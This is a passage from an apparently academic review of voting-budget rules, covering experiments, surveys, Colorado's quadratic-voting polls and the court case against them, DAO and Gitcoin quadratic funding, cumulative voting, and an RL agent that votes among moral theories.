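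Most of the experiments with a fixed minority also shuffled the committees after every round. Casella and colleagues point out that this protected the minority, because its choices were harder to predict when its members kept changing. A majority that faced the same people for a year could learn their habits, though the two sides might also learn to show each other restraint, as Liang's officials and taxpayers may have done. The agenda and Zurich experiments kept groups together, but people's preferences changed at random, so nobody had a permanent opponent.

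Finally, the experimenters assigned the strength of each participant's preferences, usually by drawing it from a single distribution that all participants knew. This gave the two sides equal average stakes and determined how to compare one person's intensity with another's. The students only had to read their intensity on a screen, whereas people outside the laboratory must work out for themselves how much a decision matters to them. Their answers may depend on how someone describes the decision or which other decisions are on the list.

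## Surveys and simulations on real political issues

Researchers can ask people about elections and policies on which they already have opinions, instead of assigning them preferences. Casella and her co-authors did this with students at Columbia University and with residents of California. Respondents said which side they were on, how much each decision mattered to them and where they would use extra votes. These answers let the researchers work out which side would have won under majority rule and which would have won with a voting budget.

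A survey yields only one election result, however many people answer it, because a budget links all the decisions on a ballot. The researchers therefore simulated more elections using a method called bootstrapping. A computer picked a respondent at random, copied all her answers, returned her to the pool and repeated this until it had an electorate as large as the original sample. Some respondents appeared several times and others not at all. The computer then counted the votes under each rule, and repeated the whole process for 10,000 electorates. The proportion of these electorates in which a minority wins at least one decision is an estimate of how often a budget would change a result.

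The method assumes that the sample resembles the wider population and that one person's preferences are independent of another's, though it keeps each person's answers together.

### A bonus vote in student elections

For *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) attached a short survey to the ballots in the spring 2006 student elections at two of Columbia's schools, the School of General Studies and Columbia College. They used only the contests with two candidates or two party lists, three in General Studies and four in the College. Students scored each contest from 1 to 10 by how much they cared about it, and said where they would cast a single bonus vote if they had one. An anonymous number linked these answers to their real votes. The survey produced 276 usable responses from General Studies and 502 from the College.

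Most students (89 per cent in General Studies and 81 per cent in the College) chose a contest to which they had given their highest score. The others rarely seemed to be looking for the contest where a vote was most likely to be pivotal, as many picked the most prominent contest and very few picked the closest. They would have had trouble identifying the closest contest anyway, since almost half of the General Studies students who predicted the presidential race named the wrong winner.

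Among the respondents, the bonus vote would not have changed any result. It came closest to changing one in the College's contest for academic affairs representative. One candidate had 230 supporters and the other had 195, but the smaller group cared more, with an average score of 6.1 against 4.9, so its total score was higher, 1,181 against 1,132. The smaller group would also have cast more bonus votes, 38 against 30, but its candidate would still have lost by 260 to 233.

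In the College resamples, the minority won at least one contest in 11 to 29 per cent of cases. The lowest figure uses the choices students reported, and the highest assumes that each student used the bonus vote on her highest-scoring contest, excluding the most one-sided of the four. Casella and colleagues summarise the range as 15 to 30 per cent. When the minority won at least one contest, total welfare rose in 86 to 96 per cent of cases and students' payoffs became more equal in at least 90 per cent.

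In General Studies, the two sides of each close contest felt about equally strongly. The minority won at least one contest in about 15 per cent of resamples, but the effect on welfare was small and inconsistent. Welfare rose in at most 72 per cent of these cases, and it fell slightly on average with the choices students actually reported. This agrees with the theory for large groups, in which minority victories raise welfare only if the minority tends to feel more strongly.

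The good result in the College depends almost entirely on the academic affairs contest, where the sample was unrepresentative of the voters. The real result was 1,060 votes to 634, a much wider margin than in the sample, and Casella and colleagues could not explain the difference. To overturn that result, more than two thirds of the loser's supporters would have had to use their bonus votes on this contest, even if none of the winner's supporters did. Only about a fifth of the loser's supporters in the sample did, so the bonus vote would almost certainly have left the real election unchanged. The resamples show that the bonus vote works well when a minority with strong feelings is nearly as large as the majority, but they don't reliably show how often that happens.

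### Four Californian propositions

Casella and Sanchez tested both rules on questions with higher stakes. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them about four propositions that campaigners hoped to put on that November's ballot. One would bring back bilingual teaching in public schools. Another would make state police check the immigration status of people who committed an offence and report undocumented immigrants to the federal authorities. A third would lengthen the time teachers must work before gaining tenure, and the fourth would require a public vote on infrastructure projects costing more than $2 billion. They chose these four from a list of ten after a trial survey, because they wanted propositions that were clear, unlikely to produce a landslide and important to at least some voters.

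Respondents first voted on each proposition and divided 100 points among the four according to importance. Half of them then received one bonus vote to add to their regular votes. The other half used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they chose one of four colours:

| Colour | Number of votes | Weight of each vote | Total weight | Exact weight under quadratic voting with four credits |
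|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.15 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each vote had to go to a different proposition, so a person who chose red had twice the weight of a blue vote on one proposition and no vote on the other three. Under this design, people still have to give up increasing amounts of influence elsewhere to add weight on one proposition, and they don't have to do the arithmetic. But they can't, for example, cast a heavy vote on one proposition and a light vote on another. To give respondents a reason to choose carefully, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organisation supporting each proposition that passed under the new rule.

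After excluding careless or unusable answers, they had 306 people in the storable-votes sample and 313 in the quadratic-voting sample. Neither rule changed any of the four outcomes. The result on the immigration proposition came closest to changing. In the quadratic-voting sample, the proposition failed by 136 votes to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting.

In the storable-votes sample, the immigration proposition would have passed if total intensity had decided the outcome. It had slightly fewer supporters than opponents, 125 to 129, but the supporters gave it more total points. The bonus votes widened the gap, and it failed by 181 to 170. Sixteen supporters ranked immigration first but used their bonus vote elsewhere, compared with seven opponents. Fourteen opponents used their bonus vote on immigration without ranking it first, compared with six supporters.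 These differences could be due to chance, but in a close contest they were enough to keep the bonus vote from working as intended.

### Comparing the rules in resamples

When Casella and Sanchez resampled the two groups separately, each rule improved on majority rule in its own group. Storable votes raised the average share of surplus from about 72 to 86 per cent, and quadratic voting raised it from about 95 to 98 per cent. We cannot tell from these figures which rule is better, because majority rule happened to work much better in the quadratic voting group. So Casella and Sanchez pooled the two groups and simulated both rules on the same people. Each person had used only one of the rules, so they had to assume how she would vote under the other, and they tried three different assumptions. In the table, each pair of figures gives storable votes first and quadratic voting second.

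| How people are assumed to vote | Resamples with a minority victory | Share of surplus | Minority victories that lowered total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the patterns found in the survey | 18% / 32% | 94% / 96% | 14% / 18% |
| As theory recommends | 20% / 39% | 95% / 99% | 9% / 3% |
| Half as theory recommends, half at random | 17% / 29% | 93% / 95% | 19% / 17% |
| Average | 18% / 34% | 94% / 97% | 14% / 13% |

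Majority rule achieved 89 per cent of the surplus on the same data, because on most of the propositions the larger side also had more points. Minorities won at least one proposition almost twice as often under quadratic voting as under storable votes, but many of the extra victories brought only small gains. For both quadratic voting and storable votes, welfare was lower than under majority rule in about one in seven of the resamples with a minority victory.

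The differences in average share of surplus are not statistically significant. The difference in the frequency of minority victories is significant by the usual tests, but the observations in those tests are 10,000 resamples of the same 619 people. More resamples make the calculation more precise without adding any information about Californians.

The size of the difference also depends on how one combines the two groups. An earlier version of the study, *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting. An Experiment on Four California Propositions* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019), kept the groups separate but adjusted each so that its opinions on immigration matched those of all respondents combined. Minority victories then appeared in 29 per cent of resamples under storable votes and 38 per cent under quadratic voting. Each rule raised the share of surplus by seven percentage points, from 84 to 91 per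 cent for storable votes and from 91 to 98 per cent for quadratic voting.

The small size of the simulated electorates also matters. Among 254 voters who are almost evenly split, the lead typically varies by about 16 votes from one resample to the next, so a lead of 4 often disappears. In an electorate of ten million, the same percentage lead would be about 157,000 votes and would typically vary by only about 3,000, so the result would be nearly the same every time. For a whole state, the figures of 18 and 34 per cent therefore mostly reflect how uncertain we are about its residents' preferences. They are more informative about a town or an association with a few hundred voters, where the balance of opinion can shift with who takes part.

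### Too many heavy votes

The respondents' most consistent mistake under quadratic voting was to concentrate their votes too much. Forty per cent chose the single red vote, although only 24 per cent should have done so given their own points. Fewer than 10 per cent chose the four blue votes. Suppose a person gives the propositions 40, 30, 20 and 10 points. Votes proportional to her points would have weights of about 1.5, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.4, and the closest available choice is three green votes. But Casella and Sanchez estimate that people tended to choose the red vote once their first priority had about a third more points than their second, as it does here. Under the theory, they should have done so only when it had more than twice as many. About half of the choices did not fit this estimated pattern. Once people had chosen a colour, however, they usually put their votes on the propositions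 they cared about most.

The table shows how this affects welfare. If people vote as theory recommends, quadratic voting achieves 99 per cent of the surplus, and welfare falls in 3 per cent of the resamples with a minority victory. With the voting patterns found in the survey, it achieves 96 per cent, and welfare falls in 18 per cent of those resamples. Storable votes are less affected, because the only mistake a person with one bonus vote can make is to put it on the wrong issue, and 74 per cent of respondents put it on their top priority.

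Purely random mistakes do little damage. When Casella and Sanchez had the computer assign everyone's extra votes at random, average welfare was the same as under majority rule. They also tried adding one regular vote per proposition to quadratic voting, so that people who chose red would still have a say on everything. In the pooled data, this reduced the frequency of minority victories from 34 to 21 per cent and the proportion that lowered welfare from 13 to 11 per cent. But the regular votes also prevented some minority victories that would have raised welfare, and the average share of surplus fell from 97 to 95 per cent.

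These results don't directly measure what happens to a systematic minority, because the smaller side on immigration may not be the same people as the smaller side on bilingual education. Casella and Sanchez also calculated how unequally victories were distributed among individuals, weighting each victory by the points the person had given it. Inequality usually fell under both rules, because people won more often on the questions they cared about. The exception was storable votes with respondents' actual choices, where the problem with the immigration proposition reappeared.

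### Quadratic voting as a way to ask questions

Pollsters can use quadratic voting in surveys that don't decide anything. Since the 1930s, most surveys have relied on the Likert scale, on which people mark how strongly they agree or disagree with a statement. The scale is easy to use, but respondents can say they feel very strongly about everything. Quadratic voting gives them a fixed budget of credits, so they have to choose which issues matter most to them.

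Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, compared quadratic voting with a seven-point Likert scale in an online survey of registered American voters. The survey covered ten policies, including banning abortion, raising the minimum wage and repealing President Obama's health care law. About 1,100 people answered on the Likert scale, about 1,050 divided 100 credits among the policies, and about 1,050 did both, with the Likert scale first.

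People with credits took more care, spending about 132 seconds on their answers, compared with 102 under the Likert scale. They also went back to change their votes on a third of the policies, compared with a twelfth under the Likert scale. Their answers distinguished more between policies. Among people who used both methods, 13 per cent gave the strongest possible Likert answer on at least eight of the ten policies, but only 7 per cent cast three or more votes on that many when using credits.

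At the end of the survey, Quarfoot and colleagues asked everyone which issues they would like information about in order to take action. Of the people who strongly favoured a policy on the Likert scale, 42 per cent asked for information about it, and nearly the same share of those who cast three or more votes in favour did so. Within the latter group, people who cast exactly three votes were less likely to ask than those who cast four, five or more, so the number of votes distinguished between people whom the Likert scale put into one category.

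Ticking a box is a weak sign of commitment because it requires no sacrifice. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, used more demanding tests. They surveyed 3,551 people from a panel designed to represent the American population and randomly assigned each person to one of three methods: a Likert scale, a Likert scale followed by a question about how important the issue was to them personally, or quadratic voting with 100 credits for ten issues. Respondents then had a chance of winning $100 and could promise part of it to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, some of them could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also reduce a payment to another participant who had taken a particular side on guns and immigration.

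Quadratic voting distinguished best between people who acted on their opinions and people who did not. For the donations, its advantage over the plain Likert scale was large and statistically significant. For the tasks four months later, the estimated relationship between answers and behaviour was at least twice as strong as with the Likert scale. Adding the question about importance to the Likert scale strengthened the relationship by at most half, and the gain was never statistically significant. But fewer people took part in the later tasks, and for those tasks Cavaillé and colleagues could not show that quadratic voting was better than the Likert scale with the extra question.

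Their measure compares people at opposite ends of each scale, which somewhat favours quadratic voting. Seven votes on one issue take 49 of the 100 credits, so only the most committed people reach the end of the scale, while anyone can tick "a great deal". This helps identify who cares most, but the votes may not predict an average person's behaviour much more accurately. Cavaillé and colleagues say the answers contained more noise as well as more information.

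The choice of method can still change what researchers conclude. On the Likert scale, nearly all men and women strongly favoured equal pay for equal work, so self-interest seemed to matter little. With credits, the more votes people cast for equal pay, the more likely they were to be women. Both sexes held the same opinion, but women were more willing to give something up for it. A voting budget has to capture such differences for a group to win the decisions that affect it most.

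*I can show what I really like*, a study by Ti-Chung Cheng and co-authors, also compared quadratic voting with the Likert scale for setting priorities when resources are limited. It found that quadratic votes matched people's behaviour more closely.

It is less clear why the method works. Preliminary results from Cheng's group, reported by Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), suggest that it needs both a limited budget, which forces people to choose, and the quadratic rule. A budget in which every vote used the same number of credits did no better than the Likert scale, and neither did the quadratic rule without a limit on credits. Cavaillé and colleagues still regard the question as open and have published software that lets other researchers vary the number of credits and how many each vote uses.

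### The effort of dividing a budget

Quadratic surveys take more effort to complete, and some people quit. In Cavaillé and colleagues' survey, 6 per cent dropped out with quadratic voting and 1 per cent with the other methods, although those who left did not differ noticeably in party or ideology. Quarfoot and colleagues found almost no difference in completion, but their respondents rated quadratic voting slightly lower, at 7.9 out of 10 compared with 8.5 for the Likert scale. Some complained that the credits required for extra votes prevented them from saying how they really felt.

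Leftover credits create a subtler problem. Someone who casts 7, 5, 4 and 3 votes on four issues has spent 99 of her 100 credits. She may spend the last one on an issue she has no opinion about, just to use it up. Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that this happened often, because surprisingly few people cast zero votes on an issue. Such votes are a nuisance in a survey, but in a binding decision they could let the people who care least about an issue tip a close result.

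*Organize, Then Vote* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better screen design would make the task easier. Forty people divided credits among either 6 or 24 public causes. Half used an ordinary list, while the other half first sorted the causes into positive, neutral and negative groups and then voted with them arranged in that order. Afterwards everyone rated the effort on a standard scale from 0 to 100.

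| | Ordinary list | Sorting first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 causes | 39 | 30 |
| 24 causes | 34 | 43 |

These are median scores from only ten people in each group, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Sorting seemed to make the short survey easier and the long one harder. With the ordinary list, 24 causes seemed no more tiring than 6, which may mean that people stopped trying to compare everything on the long list. The interviews and recordings support this reading. People who sorted first spent longer on each cause and jumped around the list less. Eleven of the 20 people who sorted first were pleased with their final answer, compared with six of the 20 who used the ordinary list.

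Of the 40 people, 39 said working out their own preferences was mentally demanding, while only a quarter mentioned the strain of tracking credits. Software can do the arithmetic, but deciding whether one cares more about hospitals or schools is harder to automate. If people form their priorities while they answer, the screen layout and the choice of issues can affect those priorities. Cavaillé and colleagues expect that adding an item such as a wealth tax would change people's votes on the other issues, but they have not measured by how much.

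### Binding votes, campaigns and learning

A person answering a survey can put her votes where her feelings are strongest. If the result were binding, she would also have reason to consider where her votes were likely to change the outcome. The $250 donations in the California study hardly created this incentive, since one vote among 300 was unlikely to affect them. Binding results might also make people more careful, so it is hard to say whether surveys make the voting rules look better or worse than they are.

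Campaigns would change the voting in ways that resampling cannot reproduce. The simulations treat people as independent, so one person's misplaced vote tends to cancel another's, but a campaign moves thousands of people in the same direction. It could tell a minority's members which decision to concentrate their votes on, giving them the coordination that small minorities need in theory. It could also tell the majority where to defend itself, or persuade people to use their votes on a question that matters little to them. In the California study, a few dozen misplaced bonus votes made storable votes perform noticeably worse.

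Respondents also used each rule only once and never saw the consequences. Someone who put everything on a red vote and then lost three other propositions by narrow margins might spread her votes the next time, and someone who saw her opponents run out of votes might learn to wait. Cavaillé and colleagues questioned some people again after four months, but they had not won or lost anything through their earlier votes.

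*Does QVSR Improve Policy RLE* describes a pilot quadratic survey of residents in Brisbane's Gabba Ward and looks at whether councillors' decisions come closer to residents' priorities when councillors have the results. The councillors still make the decisions, so residents who spend their credits on one issue are not guaranteed more influence over it.

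## Use by legislatures, cities and online organisations

Public bodies that have tried quadratic voting have mostly used it as Brisbane did, to advise the people who still make the final decision. The longest trial took place in Colorado, where state legislators used it between 2019 and 2023 to decide which bills deserved money.

### Ranking bills in Colorado

Each year Colorado's budget committee sets aside a small part of the state budget for programmes that legislators propose in separate bills. In 2019 it set aside about $40 million, and by April more than 100 bills, costing over $120 million in total, were competing for that money. Democrats controlled both chambers, so they were choosing mainly among their own proposals.

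In most years party leaders had chosen the bills, or members had lobbied each other until a list emerged. In 2018 Chris Hansen, a Democratic representative, tried giving each House Democrat 15 votes to cast for 15 different bills. He told The Colorado Sun (2019) that this produced a "big blob" of bills with about the same support. A member's vote counted the same whether she thought a bill was vital or merely useful.

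The next year, 41 House Democrats received 100 tokens each to spend on 107 bills under the quadratic rule. A member could cast ten votes for one bill, or five votes for each of two bills and one vote for each of 50 others. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, no member spent all their tokens on one bill, and many cast a few votes for each of many bills. A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin, and five of the top ten were health care bills.

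The poll separated the favourites from the rest, which the 2018 vote had failed to do. But another method that let members set priorities might have worked just as well. Senate Democrats, who worried about glitches in the new software, ranked their favourite bills instead. Senator Rachel Zenzinger, who chaired their appropriations committee, thought ranking was simpler and led to a similar result. Comparing the two lists doesn't show how the choice of method affected them, because House members mostly picked bills that had started in the House.

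Leaders then combined the lists and funded more than 40 bills, partly by trimming the cost of lower priorities. They also funded some bills that had ranked low in both chambers, including an overhaul of sales tax collection. Referendums on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, two of the session's most important measures, also received few votes. Hansen thought his colleagues had saved their tokens because they expected these measures to go ahead anyway. If he was right, members were considering whether their votes would change the outcome, and the totals understated how much they cared about the safest bills.

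RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* describes the later polls. RadicalxChange is a nonprofit that promotes quadratic voting and supplied the software, so its favourable account should be read with some caution. Democrats in both chambers held polls in 2021, when more than 80 bills competed for $50 million, and again in 2022 and 2023. Senate Republicans also held one in 2022.

State agencies also used the method from 2020. In one case, a task force of ten public and private agencies considered 19 proposals and strongly supported creating a new agency for behavioural health. The governor agreed. In other cases, the governor's office did not adopt the results, which disappointed some participants.

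Legislators disagreed about how much their polls mattered. KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023) reported that Hansen said the results "highly correlate" with which bills pass. The Senate president, Steve Fenberg, called the poll "just one data point". A former senator, Kerry Donovan, blamed it for the failure of her bill on wildfire investigations. The correlation doesn't show how much the polls mattered, since popular bills would probably have passed without one. A low rank also didn't always stop a bill. In 2023 the legislature approved an "In God We Trust" licence plate that had come near the bottom of the Democrats' list.

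These polls provide little evidence about whether a voting budget can protect a minority from a hostile majority. Each party polled only its own members, and the results were not binding. Republicans therefore had no credits in the Democrats' polls, and in 2019 a Republican bill on housing tax credits dropped out of consideration because no Democrat championed it strongly. Members were also dividing money among many proposals, so most could hope to get something and no group risked losing every decision.

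### A court rules against secret ballots

The Colorado polls were anonymous. RadicalxChange sent each member a private link, reported only the totals to the legislature and deleted the individual ballots. Hansen thought anonymity freed members from their colleagues' pressure and so revealed what they really wanted.

In July 2023 the nonprofit Public Trust Institute and a private citizen, David Fornof, sued. The legislators argued that they had filled in the ballots alone, discussed nothing and made no final decision. In the Denver District Court's *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024), Judge David Goldberg rejected these arguments. He held that ranking bills was part of making policy, that sending separate ballots through a vendor still amounted to a meeting, and that the anonymous poll broke the state's ban on secret ballots. He barred the legislators from using quadratic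 voting without full transparency, but called the rule itself lawful and useful when legislators use it openly.

The case shows a conflict between preventing collusion and holding representatives accountable. Citizens voting for themselves can use a secret ballot to guard against collusion, but elected representatives must answer to their constituents. If constituents can see how their representatives voted, so can party leaders, lobbyists and vote-trading partners.

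Deleting the ballots also destroyed the best evidence about how the polls worked. Researchers could have used the ballots to check whether members with unusual priorities won more of what they wanted than they would have with equal votes, or whether groups of members had coordinated.

In April 2024 the Democrats switched to an optional online survey. Members could choose a limited number of bills in each of three categories, and their names and choices were public, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024). The survey replaced quadratic voting, according to Goodland's *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend money on*. No later quadratic poll in the legislature is known.

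### Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon

Taiwan's government has used quadratic voting with the general public in its Presidential Hackathon, an annual competition for teams that propose solutions to social, economic and environmental problems. *When We Wish Together We Accomplish Together* (2020), published by PDIS, a government office for digital innovation, describes the third competition. Every citizen with a verified account on the government's participation website received 99 points to spend on the teams during one week in April.

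The public's votes improved a team's chances of advancing, but a panel of judges also scored the teams. Differences of one or two points, and sometimes less, often decided which teams reached the last 20 and the last ten, so public votes could have made a difference. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, said the organisers used quadratic voting both online and in a face-to-face panel, and that five teams won each year.

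With 99 points, a voter can cast at most nine votes for one team, because nine votes use 81 points and ten would need 100. The remaining 18 points are enough for four votes for a second team and one vote each for two more, so even a voter with a single favourite has a reason to look at other teams. She may also use up her points on teams she knows nothing about, as some respondents seem to have done in the American survey by Quarfoot and colleagues. Colorado's Democrats also received 99 credits in 2023.

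Verified accounts give some protection against people voting several times. It is hard to say what the quadratic rule added without turnout figures or a comparison with one vote per person. The competition also had no permanent losing side, since voters chose among many teams.

As in the Colorado polls, colleagues in other public trials have used quadratic voting to put a long list in order. The German branch of Volt, a pro-European party, used it to rank topics for its manifesto, and the city council of Gramado in Brazil used it to set priorities for the year.

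### Votes that carry out their own results

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) manages money or software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Its members vote with tokens that they can buy and sell. When a proposal passes, software can carry it out automatically, so a DAO vote may be more binding than the votes in Colorado and Taiwan.

The usual rule in a DAO is one vote per token, which gives most of the power to a few large holders. Typically, only about 5 per cent of the tokens are used in a vote. Quadratic voting could reduce the power of large holders, because someone with 100 times as many tokens would have only ten times as many votes. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) found that it had attracted much theoretical interest but had few applications.

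The main obstacle is that anyone can open as many accounts as she likes. *Concave is the New Linear* replays 50 recent proposals, ten from each of five large DAOs, under other voting rules. Under quadratic voting, an attacker who split her tokens among many accounts would have had between 1,172 and 4,039 times as many votes as with one account. At Uniswap, which runs a cryptocurrency exchange, she could have won a $300 million vote for about $75,000. An honest voter with the same money in one account would have had less than 0.5 per cent of the votes needed.

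Charging a fee for every account does not solve the problem. The attacker opens fewer accounts, but once she spends more than a certain amount, her votes still grow in proportion to her spending. A fee that rose with each extra account might work, but the organisation would have to know which accounts belonged to the same person.

These figures describe possible attacks on a rule that the five organisations don't use, and they assume an attacker who splits her tokens perfectly. They also apply to systems where voting power depends on how many tokens a person owns, not to systems that give each verified person the same credits.

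### Matching donations to public projects

A related rule called quadratic funding has a much longer record online. It divides a pool of money among projects according to how many people donate to each and how much they give. The rule takes the square root of each donation, adds up the roots and squares the total. If 100 people give a project $1 each, the roots add up to 100 and the formula gives $10,000. If one person gives $100, the root is 10 and the formula gives $100, so the pool adds nothing to the donation. In practice, organisers scale the amounts added to donations to fit the money available.

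Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, adopted quadratic funding soon after economists proposed it. Software foundations, charities and companies supply the matching money, and individual donors determine where it goes. This makes the results binding, unlike those of most quadratic polls. But donors use their own money, so people with more to spare still have more influence, and donors do not receive equal budgets to spread over a list of decisions.

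Because many small donations attract more matching money than one large donation, false accounts are profitable here too. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* reports how the platform tried to detect them in its fourteenth round and compares earlier rounds:

| Round | Estimated share of false accounts | Share of accounts flagged | Accounts that people checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6% | 5% | 1,400 |
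| 12 | 16% | 28% | 6,000 |
| 13 | 14% | 12% | 12,000 |
| 14 | 22% | 36% | 3,000 |

In round 14, Gitcoin flagged 16,073 of 44,886 donors and ignored their donations when it divided the matching money. Many of these people were probably donating from several accounts to get free tokens that projects might later give their donors, not to steal from the pool, but their donations still distorted the results.

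Gitcoin's checks flagged honest donors and missed false accounts. Gitcoin estimated that about 9,900 accounts in round 14 were false. Even if it caught every one, it also flagged more than 6,000 honest donors, or more than one in six. In round 13 it flagged fewer accounts than it believed were false, so it must have missed some. Gitcoin partly blamed the errors in round 14 on having cut the number of manual checks, but it had also flagged too many accounts in round 12, when it did twice as many. All these estimates rely on human reviewers' judgement of which accounts look false, because nobody knew the true number.

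Checking identities beforehand also has a drawback. Gitcoin donors who linked their accounts to services such as Google, or to other proofs of identity, could raise the weight of their donations from 50 to 150 per cent. Those who could not or would not do this had a third of the influence of a fully verified donor. Gitcoin pointed out that strict verification could concentrate power among the few people who completed it.

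Genuine donors can distort the results too, as Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) explain in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*. Quadratic funding reaches the best outcome in theory if each donor considers only her own benefit. If she also donates for a friend's sake, the friend's benefit counts twice, once through each of their donations, and the project gets too much money. When the pool is limited, the excess comes from other projects. Suppose one project benefits two people and another benefits one person, all three equally. The first project deserves more support, but nearly all the matching money goes to the second if the person it benefits has enough friends who donate for her sake.

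Something like this seems to have happened at Gitcoin. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed funding rounds, and six of them said that the rule favoured the most popular projects too much, with one calling it "a popularity contest". Donors had little time to read dozens of descriptions and gave to projects they already knew, so a team could gain more from advertising than from better work. Another manager thought the problem would partly correct itself, because a heavily advertised project that delivered nothing would lose its supporters.

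Miller and colleagues designed a rule that rewards support from different social groups. For each pair of groups, it adds up the contributions to a project from members of only the first group, does the same for members of only the second, multiplies the two sums and takes the square root. Ignoring some weights, $50 from each side adds 50 to the project's score, while $100 from one side and nothing from the other adds zero. Gitcoin had little information about its donors' social lives, so it treated the donors to each project as a group.

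Since late 2023, 32 of 38 rounds have used this rule or a mixture of the old and new ones, distributing about $4 million. All eight managers thought it divided money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, since a donation no longer guaranteed more matching money and advertising had become less effective. The sample is small, and Miller and colleagues were evaluating their own invention. The new rule also did better in their computer simulations, but these had 25 people funding a single project, which leaves out the competition between projects that caused the trouble.

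The correction has a serious drawback for minorities. People who share a need may all support the same project without coordinating, and the new rule treats their agreement as less informative. One manager complained that it penalised donors who had independently reached the same conclusion. If a minority forms a single group and nobody outside it supports its project, the project gets no matching money, however much its members care. Groups with many loyal friends could abuse the old rule, but it let such a minority get some matching money without outside support.

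Quadratic funding remains in use on a smaller scale. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* covers two rounds for open-source software in 2025, in which 1,286 people donated $36,657 and determined how to divide $300,000 in matching money. Each dollar donated directed about eight dollars from the pool, which made a small number of donors very influential. Gitcoin reports that donations fell from $95,278 in the previous round. However, it had also cut the number of eligible projects from 235 to 78, and donations per project rose slightly, so the fall does not prove that donors had lost interest. By then, Gitcoin was also using five other methods of allocating money.

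### Storable votes remain a proposal

No legislature, city, company or online organisation appears to have adopted storable votes for binding decisions. Casella proposed the rule with the European Central Bank and the European Union in mind, but neither uses it.

Dot voting, a common workshop exercise, is the method in everyday use that most resembles storable votes. Each participant receives a few stickers and places them next to the ideas she likes, and she can put several on one idea. As in Colorado, the group is usually choosing priorities from a list, with no opposing side trying to defeat each idea.

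### The long record of cumulative voting

Cumulative voting provides better evidence about minorities in binding votes. Illinois used it to elect its House of Representatives from 1870 to 1980, and England used it for school boards from 1870 to 1902. By 2012 more than fifty American communities were using it, all as a result of cases under the Voting Rights Act, the federal law against racial discrimination in elections. Among them, Peoria, Illinois, used it to elect half of its city council, and Amarillo, Texas, used it to elect its school board.

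Cumulative voting has ended the long exclusion of minority groups from some local governments. Chilton County, Alabama, elected its first Black commissioner of modern times in 1988, after it adopted the rule. Port Chester, a New York village where nearly half the residents were Latino, elected its first Latino trustee in 2010, in its first election under the rule.

Such victories do not show how often minority candidates win in general. These communities changed their voting rule because minorities had been losing and someone had sued. A group with the lawyers and leaders to sue may also be better than most at campaigning.

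A minority that votes together is certain of a seat if its share of the votes exceeds

1 / (S + 1)

where S is the number of seats. With five seats, it needs more than a sixth of the votes. Suppose 200 minority voters face 800 others, and everyone has five votes. If the minority gives all 1,000 of its votes to one candidate, the majority cannot shut her out, because its 4,000 votes provide only 800 each for five candidates. But if the minority divides its votes equally between two candidates, they get 500 each and both can lose. Somebody therefore has to persuade rival candidates to stand aside and tell supporters where to put their votes. A smaller minority can also win if the majority is badly organised and wastes votes on a few favourites or on too many candidates.

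Shareholders use cumulative voting to elect company directors, and seven American states have made it compulsory for at least some companies. Shareholders do not have equal budgets, because their votes depend on how many shares they own. Opponents argue that cumulative voting divides boards and harms long-term profits. Companies can weaken it by staggering their elections, which makes it harder to concentrate votes. A group needs just over 10 per cent of the votes to be sure of a seat if shareholders elect nine directors at once, but more than 25 per cent if they elect three a year. This is an example of agenda control, and whoever decides which questions share a voting budget would have a similar power.

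Electing candidates nevertheless differs from deciding a series of yes-or-no questions. In the earlier example of an election for three seats, a minority of 40 was sure of one seat against a majority of 60, even if it announced its plan. Now suppose the same people have three storable votes each and three yes-or-no decisions to make, and the minority announces that it will put all 120 of its votes on the third. The majority can win that decision with 121 votes and use its remaining 59 to win the other two, because the minority has no votes left. To win any of the yes-or-no decisions, a minority has to hide its plans or rely on the majority caring more about something else.

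Cumulative voting can give a systematic minority a seat on a board, but the board still makes its decisions by majority rule. A trustee who represents the minority can speak at meetings, propose compromises and sometimes cast the deciding vote, but if the other members always oppose her, she will lose every vote.

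## Voting budgets inside a learning agent

None of these institutions gave people a budget to spread over a series of binding yes-or-no decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) ran an early direct test of that idea in a computer program. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, they trained a simulated agent that chose each action by a vote, with voters representing moral theories rather than people.

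The agent learned by reinforcement learning, trying different actions over many runs and gradually favouring those that earned more reward. Normally the designer supplies one reward function, but Ecoffet and Lehman considered a designer who is unsure which moral theory is right. She gives each theory its own reward function and a credence, a weight that reflects her confidence in it. The credences add up to 1, and she could choose them herself or base them on a survey.

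The experiments use the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in ethics. A runaway trolley is heading towards X people, and the agent can flip a switch to divert it towards one bystander. In this simple version, all harm counts under utilitarianism, but only harm the agent actively causes counts under deontology.

| | Switch (harms one person) | Do nothing (harms X people) |
|---|---|---|
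| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

The designer could multiply each theory's rewards by its credence and add them up, but the theories have no common unit. Deontology's −1 could be −10, since either number expresses the same preference. If X is 5 and both credences are 50 per cent, the sum favours switching when deontology's reward is −1 and doing nothing when it is −10. The same problem arises when comparing how strongly different people feel, and Ecoffet and Lehman's solution is also an equal voting budget.

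### Nash voting

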